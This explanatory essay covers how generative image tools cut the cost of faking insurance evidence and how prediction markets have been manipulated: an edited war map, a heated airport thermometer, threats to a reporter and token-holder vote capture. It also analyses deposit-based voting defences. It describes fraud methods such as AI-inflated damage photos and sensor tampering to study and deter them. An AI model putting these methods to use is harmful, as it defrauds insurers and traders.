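# Synthetic media and the verification of real-world outcomes

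## Why was it cheap to check what happened, and what has changed?

Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text that a generative AI model has produced or materially altered. They matter to any institution that relies on evidence it did not gather itself. Insurers pay for damage they have seen only in photographs. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, pay out based on news reports and sensor readings. Newsrooms publish pictures that strangers send them, and researchers who test how well AI models forecast events grade the forecasts against press coverage. All of them could check what happened with little effort because convincing evidence was hard to fake, but image generators have made faking it much easier.

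Suppose a driver reports a dented car door and asks for $800. With *Easy Photo Estimate*, a service of the American car insurer GEICO, the driver photographs the damage from a few angles and uploads the pictures. An adjuster reviews them, writes an estimate and issues the payment in as little as one business day. Erie Insurance's *Getting Car Accident Damages Estimated* describes a similar process that also uses a short video, so the customer doesn't have to get a body shop's estimate or wait for an appraiser. Progressive, another American insurer, lets the customer take the estimated repair cost, less the deductible, as money instead of having the car repaired, so the driver may be the only person who ever looks at the door itself.

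The *settlement* is the decision about what happened that triggers a payment, a publication or a score. In this case, the insurer decides that the door was dented as described and that it owes $800. (Prediction markets also call this resolution.) The adjuster is the *resolver*, meaning the person, group or program that makes the decision. The photographs are the *resolution source*, meaning the report, map, sensor or record that the rules name as evidence of the outcome. A report from a police officer who had seen the car would be *corroboration*, meaning support for the claim from a second source that does not depend on the first.

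A photograph never proved that an accident happened. In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a review of image generators and visual evidence, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that staging, darkroom work and misleading captions complicated visual evidence long before AI. A driver could always photograph last year's dent and say it was new. But a photograph ruled out most other lies, because adding a dent to a picture of an undamaged door meant matching the paint, reflections and shadows. That took hours and either skill or a paid retoucher, and hardly anyone would do it for $800. An adjuster could therefore screen a claim in a few minutes, and the insurer could keep the more expensive in-person inspection in reserve. A desk appraiser at Amica can still decide that a car needs an in-person inspection, and MPI, the public insurer in the Canadian province of Manitoba, accepts only certain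 claims for estimates from photographs.

### When faking pays and when checking pays

Two inequalities describe the trade. Let G be what a successful fake brings in, F the cost of making it, d the chance that the insurer catches it, and P the penalty if that happens. The faker spends F in every case, collects G with probability 1 − d and bears P with probability d. On average, faking pays when

(1 − d)G > F + dP

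Suppose, for illustration, that the insurer catches one fake in five and that a faker who is caught loses $2,000 in cancelled cover and legal trouble. If G is $800, the expected gain from faking is $640 and the expected penalty is $400, so faking is profitable only if the fake costs less than $240 to make. Fraud would therefore lose money on average with a retoucher who charges $300, but would be profitable with a program that charges a few cents.

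The insurer can respond by catching more fakes. When a fake required a $300 retoucher, catching 18% of them was enough to make the average attempt lose money, but if fakes are free, the insurer needs to catch 29%. For an $80,000 claim with the same penalty, the required rate is between 97% and 98% whether or not the fraudster has to pay a retoucher. The fall in F, the cost of a fake, therefore matters most for small claims that come in large numbers, which institutions also have the least reason to examine one by one. It also matters more for amateurs than for professionals, since a fraud ring that had already learned to retouch could spread the cost of learning over hundreds of claims.

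The penalty is often smaller in practice than the rules suggest. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a note by the American law firm Debevoise, explains that many property policies become void if the customer intentionally misrepresents a material fact, and that state laws often make knowingly false statements to insurers a crime. But intent is difficult to prove, and an insurer that refuses a partly genuine claim outright risks a dispute over bad faith. So when the proof is not definitive, insurers often pay the undisputed amount and refuse only the inflated part. For a driver who makes a real $300 dent look like an $800 one, G is $500 and P may be close to zero. The inequality then reduces to (1 − d)G > F, and once F is also close to zero, exaggerating is profitable on average at any catch rate below 100%. The formula leaves out conscience, which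 presumably holds back most policyholders, so it describes the incentive to exaggerate but cannot predict how many people will do it.

The insurer has a sum of its own to do. A check costs V on every claim, honest or not. It saves money only on the share q of claims that are fake, and only when it catches them; each catch saves the loss L. (Here d is the catch rate of this particular check, whereas the faker cares about the whole process.) The check pays when

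V < qdL

If an insurer pays $50 per claim for a check that catches every fake, and each claim is for $800, checking every claim saves money only if more than 6.25% of them ($50/$800) are fake. Below that rate, paying the fraudulent claims costs less than checking. If the check misses four fakes in ten, the threshold rises to 10.4%, because the same spending stops fewer fakes.

This calculation omits two effects, one that weakens the case for checking and one that strengthens it. A check that wrongly flags honest customers does harm that V doesn't include, and Debevoise warns insurers not to overcorrect and so delay or deny legitimate claims. A check that customers know about raises d in the faker's calculation and may deter some people from submitting fakes, which is one reason to audit even a fraction of claims.

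The two sums are connected through q. When F falls, faking becomes profitable for more people, so q may rise, and a $50 check that was a waste of money at 2% becomes worth buying at 7%. Whether q has risen varies by trade and cannot be inferred from the price of a fake. Wu and colleagues caution that public reporting cannot be used to measure how common misuse of the current generators is.

### What a fake cost by late 2026

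Image generators used to be bad at rendering text, which matters because so much evidence consists of text, such as receipts, invoices, notices, number plates and screenshots of bank transfers. In April, PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new model could render small text and user interface elements, and could imitate photographs down to "the tiny flaws that add realism". It could also produce up to eight images from one request while keeping people and objects consistent across them. According to Wu and colleagues, Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference pictures and keeps five characters consistent.

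The most useful ability for the driver with the door is editing by conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), published in September, describes a model that is better at changing only what the user asks for and at keeping earlier changes through several rounds. The driver can start from a genuine photograph of the car in its usual parking place and ask for a dent, then a deeper crease, then some scraped paint. The number plate and the street remain real. Debevoise illustrates its warning with a photograph of minor car damage and the same photograph after AI had made the damage worse. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers a sensible rule for such cases, which is that an image is synthetic for a given purpose when a generative step materially changes the property in question. By that rule, the altered photograph is synthetic for an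 adjuster assessing the dent, even if most of it came from a camera.

Fake images now cost very little to make. Google's *Start building with Nano Banana 2 Lite and Gemini Omni Flash* lists the Lite model at $0.034 per image at roughly a thousand pixels across, with each image ready in 4 seconds. A faker can make a hundred attempts for $3.40 and keep only the best one. Video costs $0.10 per second, or a dollar for a ten-second clip. That was the longest clip the video model could make at its release in June, when Google acknowledged that it still had some trouble keeping characters consistent as the scene changed. By November, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people were making 4 billion images a week with the company's tools for all purposes, and the quickest images took six seconds.

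Companies that run such models on their own servers can refuse requests and close accounts. This probably doesn't help much with a dented door, since a request to add a dent looks the same whether it comes from a fraudster or from someone illustrating a road-safety leaflet. Users can also avoid the company altogether by running a generator with open weights, which anyone can download and use at home. Wu and colleagues list generators of this kind, including Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1, which accepts up to ten reference images.

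Most of these descriptions come from the vendors, and Wu and colleagues note that the accuracy of lettering still varies with the script, font size and layout. But an unreliable model can still be enough for a false claim, because its user can pick the best of a hundred results and has to get it past only one adjuster, once. F has not fallen to zero, because the driver still needs a policy, a car and a consistent story to tell over the phone.

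### Why eight matching pictures are no better than one

Debevoise's list of countermeasures begins with a request for several photographs of the damage, taken from different angles and distances, with a reference object to show scale. This was good advice when faking damage meant retouching photographs. Three photographs from the same driver never strictly corroborated one another, because they all depended on the driver's honesty, but they made faking the damage more work. A forger had to show the same dent from the front, from the side and from close up, with the correct lighting each time.

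Requiring several pictures protects less against fakes than it used to. Suppose one would-be faker in ten can produce a convincing picture, and each further picture is independent and equally hard to fake. Requiring three pictures then lets through one faker in a thousand. But if a single generator makes all three from the same reference images, a faker who can produce one convincing picture can almost always produce the others, so the requirement lets through close to one in ten. Wu and colleagues conclude that agreement among images made from common references is weak corroboration. Jia and colleagues make the more general point that agreement between signals is informative only when one understands how the signals depend on each other.

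Accurate surroundings can also mislead. Some generators now search the web before producing an image, and can place the right street sign or company logo in a scene that never took place. An adjuster or editor who confirms that the sign stands on that corner still hasn't learned whether a collision happened there. Several pictures can still help if they come from unconnected people, or if the resolver chooses the shots, as when an adjuster directs the driver over live video to pan and zoom. But live inspection takes staff time, which brings back the V that the uploaded photograph was meant to save.

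### Three ways to get a false settlement

Everything so far concerns a person who *fabricates the evidence*, like the driver who makes a false picture and gives it to an honest adjuster. Image generators have made this fraud easier, but a settlement can also go wrong in two other ways, both older than generative AI.

Someone can *corrupt the source* that the resolver relies on. For example, a repair shop that the insurer trusts might write an $800 estimate for a $300 dent, or a bettor might hold something warm against the thermometer used to settle a market on tomorrow's temperature. Even the best AI-detection software would find nothing in the file, because the estimate really does come from the shop and the reading from the thermometer.

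Someone can also *capture the resolver*. The driver bribes the adjuster, or, in a market whose participants vote on what happened, a bettor with a large stake acquires enough votes to decide the result. The settlement is then false even if all the evidence is sound.

One of these frauds can also lead to another. If a fabricated picture deceives a news outlet that a market's rules name as the resolution source, the market's resolver receives an authentic report of an event that never occurred. Fabricated evidence has then corrupted the market's source, and it is fair to count the image generator among the causes of the loss. It is not fair to do so when the weak point was a thermometer or a vote.

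Three technical tools are meant to deal with fabricated evidence. A *detector* is software that estimates from the content alone whether a model generated or altered it. *Provenance* is a record of a file's origin and edits. The main open standard for attaching this record to a media file, with a cryptographic signature, is Content Credentials (C2PA). A *watermark* is a hidden signal that a generator places in its output so that a matching detector can recognise it. All three concern the file's history. As Jia and colleagues observe, a valid signed record can support the chain of custody without establishing that the event in the picture occurred. None of the three would expose an unedited photograph of last year's dent presented as new damage.

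## How do prediction markets decide what happened, and how have they been deceived?

Unlike a driver making an insurance claim, a bettor on a prediction market usually can't supply the evidence himself, because the rules of the bet name a record that someone else keeps, such as a government statistic, a battle map or a weather station's readings. A bettor who wants a false result therefore has to alter that record or influence the people who interpret it. In several cases since early 2025, someone seems to have done one or the other, and none of these cases required an image generator.

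### What the bettor buys

Prediction markets trade in *event contracts*, which are bets on questions with a yes-or-no answer. On Kalshi, an American exchange, a "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens and a "no" contract pays $1 if it doesn't, according to Kalshi's *Market Settlement*. People buy and sell the contracts until trading closes, so the price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. Someone who pays $64 for 100 "yes" contracts at 64 cents each gets back either $100 or nothing.

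The cheapest contracts offer a cheat the best return. When traders think an event is nearly impossible, a "yes" contract may cost a third of a cent, and a false settlement then returns about 300 times the stake. An insurance policy limits how much the insurer can lose on a claim, but a market sets no limit on the possible gain from a false settlement. That gain depends on how much other people are willing to bet, and they can keep betting while the outcome is in dispute.

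### On Kalshi, the exchange decides

Kalshi resolves its own markets. Each contract's terms name one or more "source agencies", and after the contract expires, the exchange applies its rules to the information from the source, as Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* explains. The wait is usually about three hours after the outcome becomes known, or longer if the agency's data is late, according to Kalshi's *Market FAQs*. *FOOTBALLGAMEWIN*, Kalshi's terms for bets on American football games, ranks eight sources, from the league at the top to the game's official broadcaster at the bottom. A weather contract, by contrast, settles on the official measurement at one specified station, according to *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* (Shepstone, 2026).

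A trader who thinks Kalshi has made a mistake can do little about it. Kalshi reserves the right to review an outcome "at its sole discretion", and Shepstone found no formal arbitration or independent appeal. In January 2026 the exchange misgraded several markets on how many games football teams would win in the season, although nobody had tampered with the evidence. Bettors who had correctly backed the San Francisco 49ers to win more than 10.5 games got their stakes back but no winnings. Kalshi paid them in full only after a journalist's coverage had drawn more than a million views.

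### On Polymarket, a claim stands unless someone disputes it

Polymarket's international exchange keeps its bets on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that contains no information about elections, wars or the weather. To record outcomes there, Polymarket mostly uses an *optimistic oracle* from a separate project called UMA. An optimistic oracle accepts a proposed outcome unless someone posts a bond to dispute it.

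Polymarket describes the procedure in its guide for traders. A proposer names the winning outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. For the next two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the proposer gets the bond back with a reward, and every winning contract pays $1. A dispute restarts the process with a new proposal. If someone disputes that one too, holders of UMA's digital token vote on the answer. They have 24 to 48 hours to debate the evidence in UMA's chat channels and then about 48 hours to vote. A disputed market takes four to six days in all.

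Each person's vote counts in proportion to the tokens they hold. Shepstone describes two safeguards. Voters first submit sealed answers and reveal them later, which makes collusion harder, and those who vote against the majority can lose part of their deposit, a penalty called *slashing*. The designers assume that each voter will report the truth because he expects the others to do the same. But slashing penalizes disagreement with the majority even when the majority is wrong, so a voter who expects the others to answer wrongly will do better by giving the same wrong answer.

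Polymarket has more influence over how outcomes are decided than its talk of decentralization suggests. Its guide still describes proposing an outcome as open to anyone, but in August 2025 UMA approved a change that restricted proposals to a list of approved addresses. According to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025), the first list had 37 addresses, including some belonging to employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA. Anyone can still dispute a proposal. Polymarket can also publish a clarification of the rules after trading has begun, which voters are supposed to consider. Shepstone notes that on Polymarket's American exchange the company's own staff decide outcomes, much as at Kalshi.

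Votes are rare. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed Polymarket's settlements from blockchain records and counted 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposals, or about one in a hundred. In nearly every market, one person reads the source and proposes an outcome, and nobody objects within two hours. This works well for football scores, but it also means that whoever controls the source can often control the payout.

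### A map and a thermometer

In November 2025, bettors put $1.3 million into a Polymarket market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by November 15. Russian forces had reached only the outskirts, and a winning "yes" bet could earn as much as 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. Polymarket relied on an interactive map of the front line by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, to settle the market. Just before it settled, someone edited the map to show a Russian advance that had not taken place, according to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*. Polymarket paid the "yes" bettors, and by the next morning the advance was gone from the map.

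Two days later, the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank, called the edit "unauthorized and unapproved" and apologised to its readers in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025). It did not mention betting in that passage. On November 18 it removed the name of one of its geospatial researchers from its website, and a person with knowledge of the incident indicated to Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired him. ISW did not confirm this. Responsible Statecraft presents no evidence that the researcher had placed a bet himself, so the motive can only be inferred from the timing, though the inference is fairly strong.

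CryptoSlate's *How Polymarket war betting is putting civilians at risk* reports that several of Polymarket's war contracts name the ISW map as the primary source and the map of DeepState, a Ukrainian war-tracking project, as the backup if ISW's becomes unavailable. If both are offline, the resolver relies on a "consensus of credible reporting". These backups don't protect against a false map. ISW's map was online that night, so a resolver following such rules had no reason to check DeepState's. A second map could have served as corroboration only if the rules had required the two to agree. That requirement would have caused other problems, since honest mapmakers often disagree about where a front line runs.

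The suspected fraud at Charles de Gaulle airport, outside Paris, was cruder. Polymarket settled its daily bets on the highest temperature in Paris with readings from the airport's weather station. On the evening of April 6, 2026, the station recorded a sudden rise of 4°C. On April 15, the air had already begun to cool when the recorded temperature climbed from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Each rise produced the highest reading of its day. The contracts for those two days attracted about $1.4 million in bets in total, and each had more than double the usual volume.

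Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported that one trader bet $119 on April 15 that the temperature would rise past the expected high and made a profit of $21,398. The contracts must have cost about half a cent each. The trader later deleted the account. Another user, whose account was less than a month old, won nearly $14,000 on a $735 bet on April 6, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*. Nobody has shown that either trader went near the sensor.

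Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a tampering complaint with the airport police, citing "physical findings" on one of its instruments. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the April 15 spike. The popular theory that someone used a hair dryer or a lighter comes from internet forums, and in April the authorities had not said who or what they suspected. The theory is at least feasible, since meteorologist Ruben Hallali told DL News that a portable heat source near the sensor would raise the reading by several degrees in only a few minutes. He said engineers design such stations to record the weather, not "to resist deliberate interference".

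Hallali was among those who reported the anomaly. He noticed it because his company, which has clients at the airport, certifies weather data for parametric insurance policies, which pay out automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold. Insurers who depended on this thermometer were therefore already paying someone to watch it. Traders and amateur meteorologists also spotted the spike by comparing the station with others nearby, which costs almost nothing. But the contract depended on the reading at Charles de Gaulle, whatever nearby thermometers showed.

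### The reporter who kept his story

On March 10, 2026, an Iranian missile exploded in a forest near the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh and hurt no one. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported it briefly on the paper's liveblog. He didn't know that people had bet on Polymarket about whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under the market's rules, an intercepted missile did not count, even if its debris did damage. Fabian's post supported "yes", but bettors on "no" argued that the explosion came from fragments of an intercepted missile, and they pointed out that the Israeli army's daily report mentioned no strike.

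Fabian (2026) recounts in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* that strangers then wrote politely to ask for a correction. One bettor offered another journalist, an acquaintance, a share of his winnings if he could persuade Fabian to change the report. Then a man calling himself Haim wrote that if Fabian made him and others lose $900,000, they would "invest no less than that to finish you", and added details about Fabian's parents and siblings. Fabian went to the police. He told *The Washington Post* that he had considered giving in because the detail hardly mattered to anyone but the bettors, but he expected them to return with further demands.

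Published figures for the amount wagered differ widely. Fabian wrote that bettors had wagered more than $14 million on March 10. The *Post*'s report, which ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), put the amount at about $200,000 at the end of that day, with another $7 million arriving during the dispute. *How Markets Price Reality*, a policy paper by Goodell Ugalde from May, gives more than $23 million. Part of the gap may come from how the bets were counted, since total trading volume counts a contract each time it changes hands and keeps growing until the market closes. By the *Post*'s figures, the sum that depended on Fabian's few lines grew about 36-fold after he published them. When the *Post*'s article appeared, nearly a week after the explosion, Polymarket was still accepting bets, and one trader stood to win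 $1.6 million on "yes".

Polymarket condemned the threats and wrote on X that it had banned the accounts of everyone involved and would pass their details to the authorities. It did not answer the newspaper's questions about whether it could prevent such interference in future.

This was an attempt to corrupt a source, and it failed because Fabian refused. A faked screenshot of his e-mail exchange with one of the bettors also circulated on X. In it, his answer had been replaced with a message agreeing that Israel had intercepted the missile and promising a correction. Neither Fabian nor the *Post* reports how the forger made it, but it needed no AI, because anyone can alter the text of an e-mail on a computer screen before capturing the image. One person who saw the screenshot asked Fabian whether it was genuine. This fake was unusually easy to check because he could answer with a single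 word.

### Votes for events that nobody could find

When a dispute reaches UMA's token holders, a large enough holder may be able to settle the market without tampering with any evidence. Suspicion of this began with a market of more than $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April 2025. No one had confirmed a deal, but token holders voted "yes" in March. According to Shepstone, one large holder had cast 5 million tokens from three accounts, an estimated 25% of the total. Polymarket called the outcome "unprecedented" and refused refunds.

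The large holder's quarter of the votes wasn't a majority, so other holders must have voted the same way. Some may have had bets of their own or read the rules loosely. Others may have followed the large holder because they feared slashing if they voted with the losing side. The public ledger records how each account voted but not why, so these explanations are guesses.

The evidence of capture is weaker for a $16 million market on whether the Trump administration would declassify files on UFOs in 2025. After two disputes the question went to a vote, and the market settled as "yes" on December 10. For *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote* (2025), CryptoSlate searched government websites and found no declassification order, only some old Pentagon footage that officials had recently posted as part of routine publications. Angry traders accused large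 token holders of fixing the result, and pointed to purchases at 99 cents or more shortly before the settlement. One $615,000 order, placed about ten hours before the settlement, stood to gain around $1,230.

Such an order makes sense only if the buyer was nearly certain of the result. But a voter who had fixed the result could have made far more by buying earlier at a lower price, and a trader who was good at predicting UMA's voters would also have bought late. CryptoSlate identifies no voter, gives no count of the votes, and acknowledges that token holders might have treated the Pentagon's posts as technically sufficient. The case shows that a market can pay out on an event for which outsiders can find no evidence, but it doesn't show that anyone bought the vote.

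A May 2026 analysis of blockchain data by *The Wall Street Journal* provided better evidence about the voters. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises the findings. At least 60% of active UMA voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a bet on the answer. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power. One prominent voter, known as Scout, admitted that he regularly ruled on markets in which he had bets, and told the *Journal* that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest".

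Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the process "messy" and said improvements are coming. According to Webull, the company also told the *Journal* that only 0.2% of its contracts reach a UMA vote. That figure counts contracts rather than dollars, and some disputed contracts are very large. When the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement in June, bettors had $345 million in a market on a peace deal between them. The contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported that nine anonymous holders controlled half of the voting power that would decide whether the agreement qualified. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported that a lawsuit in July alleged that Polymarket's way of establishing the truth was open to manipulation.

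Some losing bettors think Polymarket steers the votes. *Polymarket Isn't a Prediction Market for the Real World* (2026), a blog post by someone who had bet on the losing side, describes a market on whether a suicide note by the financier Jeffrey Epstein would become public by May 8, 2026. A judge released a note on May 6, and UMA's voters were on course to answer "yes". Polymarket then added a clarification that the experts in the news coverage had not directly authenticated the note. A second vote came out "no", and several voters cited the clarification as their reason. Polymarket had some basis for this, since the original rules already required credible reports that Epstein had written the note. But Shepstone cites an analysis in which UMA had never overturned a Polymarket clarification, so the company's reading of the rules seems to decide most cases in which it issues a clarification.

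Everyone in the Epstein dispute knew what the judge had released. Like that dispute, many contested settlements depend on the meaning of a word. Kalshi and Polymarket each had a market on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026. She danced on stage, and both platforms had the same television footage. Polymarket paid "yes" bettors $1 per contract. Kalshi found the outcome ambiguous and settled at the last traded price, which gave its "yes" bettors 26 cents.

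### Has a generated fake ever changed a settlement?

As of early December 2026, there is no documented case of a generated image, video or article changing how a prediction market settled. The closest is the forged e-mail from Fabian, but nothing indicates that it altered the result or that AI produced it.

The lack of a known case is some evidence that such fakes are rare, but it isn't conclusive. A good fake might go unnoticed, especially in a small market where nobody wants to risk a $750 bond. In larger markets, people who have lost money look hard for an explanation. Traders quickly spotted both the altered map and the odd temperatures, and they would probably have found a fabricated news video too.

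A likelier reason is that most resolution sources don't accept material from strangers. A bettor with an image generator can't upload a picture to ISW's map or to a weather station. He would first have to fool a newsroom or a government agency, then hope that the resolver relied on its report. Markets that settle on a "consensus of credible reporting" are more exposed to this than markets that settle on an instrument reading. For now, a dishonest bettor can profit more directly by heating a weather sensor or getting help from an insider.

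If someone got a fake into a resolution source, it might only have to fool people for a few hours, because markets can pay out before it is corrected. The false advance on Myrnohrad was gone by the following morning, but Polymarket had already paid. Under Kalshi's terms for football games, any revision of the result after the contract expires likewise does not count. Rules like these let winners collect without waiting for every possible correction.

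Traders can also profit from a fake without changing how a market settles. In early 2024 someone took over the X account of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, and the odds briefly moved in markets on whether it would approve funds that hold Bitcoin. The real approval came later. A trader who had bought beforehand could have sold at the inflated price within minutes, and the markets would still have settled correctly. Generated news or video could be useful for this kind of fraud, because the fraudster only has to cause a brief panic among traders, without deceiving a resolver.

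### Large bets on small sources

ISW draws its map for lawmakers, soldiers and newspapers, who can tolerate an error that disappears by morning. The station at Charles de Gaulle serves pilots and air traffic controllers, who have no reason to distort its readings by heating it. Fabian told the *Post* that he wouldn't normally follow up on such a minor blast, because the difference between a warhead and debris doesn't matter to most people. All three sources were reliable enough for their intended users. Before the betting started, nobody could make thousands of dollars from a small error in them, so none had protection against someone who could.

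The sources didn't volunteer for this role either. ISW told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to the use of its maps for betting, and Meduza's *Ukrainian war tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025) reported a similar complaint from DeepState. In November 2025, Polymarket had close to a hundred active markets on the war, with a volume of nearly $97 million. The platform gets business from these bets, but the sources have to deal with the consequences of any interference. For example, airports use the temperature readings for take-offs and landings, and Hallali warned that an error in them can be dangerous.

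Kalshi's *Source Agency Trading Prohibitions* bars employees of a source agency, and anyone else who can influence the outcome, from trading contracts that depend on that agency. A rule like this would have forbidden an ISW mapmaker to bet on Myrnohrad. It would not have stopped him from telling a friend, and it wouldn't apply to a stranger with a hair dryer. Polymarket announced in April 2026 that the blockchain analytics firm Chainalysis would help it look for suspicious bets, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Adds New Detection Tools After Insider Bet Backlash* (2026). Such tools may identify a cheat afterwards, and the prospect of getting caught may deter some people, but they don't make the source any harder to alter.

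Registered American exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Regulatory Developments on Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*. In March 2026, staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees these exchanges, said they would expect some filings to include an assessment of how well each data source resists manipulation, the trade publication InGame reported. The Paris temperature bets took place on Polymarket's overseas exchange, which is outside this system.

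Polymarket did not respond to questions about those bets, but on April 19 it switched the source for its Paris temperature markets to Le Bourget, another airport near the city. The result still depends on one thermometer, so a cheat would need to heat only that one. If the rules used the median reading from three stations, he would have to heat two on the same evening.

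## Can deposits, votes or AI judges make market settlement reliable?

Taking readings from three weather stations makes a market's source harder to corrupt, but it doesn't address voters who have bet on the question they are deciding. UMA slashes the stake of anyone who votes against the majority, so a group that controls the majority can lie without being slashed. To deter such a group, UMA's designers rely on the damage a corrupt result should do to confidence in the token, which would reduce the value of the attackers' own holdings. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that this loss has no fixed relation to what attackers can win on a particular market, and that none of it goes to the traders they cheated. They propose a voting system that ties the penalty to the amount attackers could win.

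### Making a false vote cost more than it earns

In this design, as at UMA, a proposed outcome stands unless someone disputes it. After a dispute, the system uses the market's *open interest*, the total value of its unsettled bets, to estimate how much a false settlement could earn. Voters then commit deposits to that market, and the vote goes ahead only if the deposits are large enough. The winning answer settles the market at once, but the deposits behind it stay locked for a further period, which was 48 hours in the simulations. During that time, anyone can post a bond and appeal to a second, more trusted tier of reviewers. If the reviewers find that the vote was wrong, the settlement still stands, but the voters who supported the wrong answer lose their deposits, and the money compensates the traders who lost out.

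How large is large enough? Let π be the gain from a false settlement, W the total deposits, and α the share of the votes that attackers need to force a result. Votes are proportional to deposits, so the attackers must put at least αW at risk. Lying doesn't pay if they would lose at least as much as they gain:

αW ≥ π, or W ≥ π/α = r

If attackers stand to gain $1 million and the threshold is 50%, voters must deposit $2 million in total to make an attack unprofitable. With only $1.5 million deposited, attackers could control the vote with $750,000, lose all of it and still make a $250,000 profit. At UMA's threshold of 65%, the required total falls to about $1.54 million. A higher threshold therefore reduces the deposits required, but it also lets a smaller minority block a correct answer. At 65%, just over 35% of the votes is enough.

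A voter whose deposit backs several markets can lose it only once, no matter how many of them he corrupts. The system therefore adds up each voter's share of the markets' deposit requirements and postpones some markets if the total exceeds his deposit. Liu and colleagues prove that, under this condition, no group of voters can profit from forcing false results, even in several markets at once.

The proof assumes that someone appeals every false result and that the reviewers always recognise it as false. If the process catches only four false results in five, attackers expect to lose 80% of their deposits, so the required deposit rises from $2 million to $2.5 million. If attackers can bribe the reviewers, no deposit is large enough. The design still needs a judge everyone trusts, but much less often than an exchange that decides every market itself.

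It also needs a good estimate of π. In the dispute over the missile near Beit Shemesh, most of the money was bet after the argument began, so deposits based on the initial bets would have been far too small. The system would have to stop trading during a dispute or keep asking voters for larger deposits.

### Why honest voting looks so cheap

Deposits deter liars, but they don't give anyone a reason to spend time checking the evidence. Liu and colleagues therefore set aside a fixed pool of money for each disputed market and divide it among the voters in proportion to their deposits. Voters take part if their share covers the cost of checking.

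Suppose two voters who have each deposited $1 million are enough to secure a market, and each needs 20 minutes to check the answer. At $12 an hour, each check costs $4, so a pool of $8 would pay them both. The work is the same whether the market is worth a thousand dollars or a million, so a few large depositors can secure a big market for very little money.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on records of 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets and the deposits UMA's voters held at the time. They didn't know what checking had cost those voters, so they simulated three average costs: $0.20 for a check with an AI search tool, $1 for about five minutes of human work, and $4 for about 20 minutes. For 99% of the markets with sufficient deposits, the necessary reward was at most about $20, $120 and $480 respectively. All three are below the $750 bond that the loser of a dispute forfeits. When the researchers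 used a more cautious method and grouped the markets into the batches UMA had voted on, the figures were about $200, $1,000 and $4,000 per batch.

These sums leave out the returns voters forgo while their money is locked. If they could otherwise earn 5% a year, locking $2 million for 48 hours costs them about $550, far more than the $8 for checking.

The amount of money available is a harder limit. For 24 markets, the required deposits exceeded everything UMA's voters had. The dollar value of the voters' deposits has declined since 2025, and on some dates it would have been too low to secure a market with $5 million of open interest, which needs about $7.7 million. If a false result in the $345 million market on an Iran peace deal could have earned someone even a tenth of that sum, the voters would have needed about $53 million in deposits. Liu and colleagues would send such markets straight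 to the trusted reviewers, so the biggest bets would depend on the people the vote was supposed to relieve.

### If paying to check doesn't reveal the truth

The model assumes that a voter who makes the effort to check learns the correct answer. This is reasonable for most of the disputes that UMA has handled. Of 3,323 past votes that Liu and colleagues collected, 54% ended in "too early" and only 2% in "unknown". "Too early" means that someone proposed an outcome before the rules allowed it, which a voter can check with little more than the rules and the date.

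Synthetic media could make checking more expensive. If a market on whether a politician attended a private meeting had a dozen convincing videos on each side, each voter might need ten hours to check instead of five minutes, raising the cost per voter from $1 to $120. The deposit requirement π/α would stay the same, because neither the prize nor the threshold has changed. The necessary rewards would rise proportionally, so the $120 that covered 99% of markets would become $14,400. A market with $1 million at stake could afford that. A small market that one large depositor can secure would need only about $120, but if people have bet just a few hundred dollars on it, even $120 is hard to justify.

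The damage would probably begin before any vote. Someone has to notice a false proposal within two hours and risk $750 to dispute it, and the model doesn't cover that person's incentives. If they need ten hours to be sure the proposal is false, they may let it pass, and the voters never see it.

A fake that careful checking can't expose is worse for the system than one that is expensive to expose, because honest voters could lose their deposits. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a fake deceives the voters together and that reviewers later discover the truth, perhaps because a witness comes forward. Each of the two voters with $1 million deposited then faces an expected loss of $10,000, and the pool must rise from $8 to about $20,200 to make voting worthwhile. Careful people would stop voting long before fakes became common, unless the system forgave honest mistakes, in which case an attacker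 could claim to have made one.

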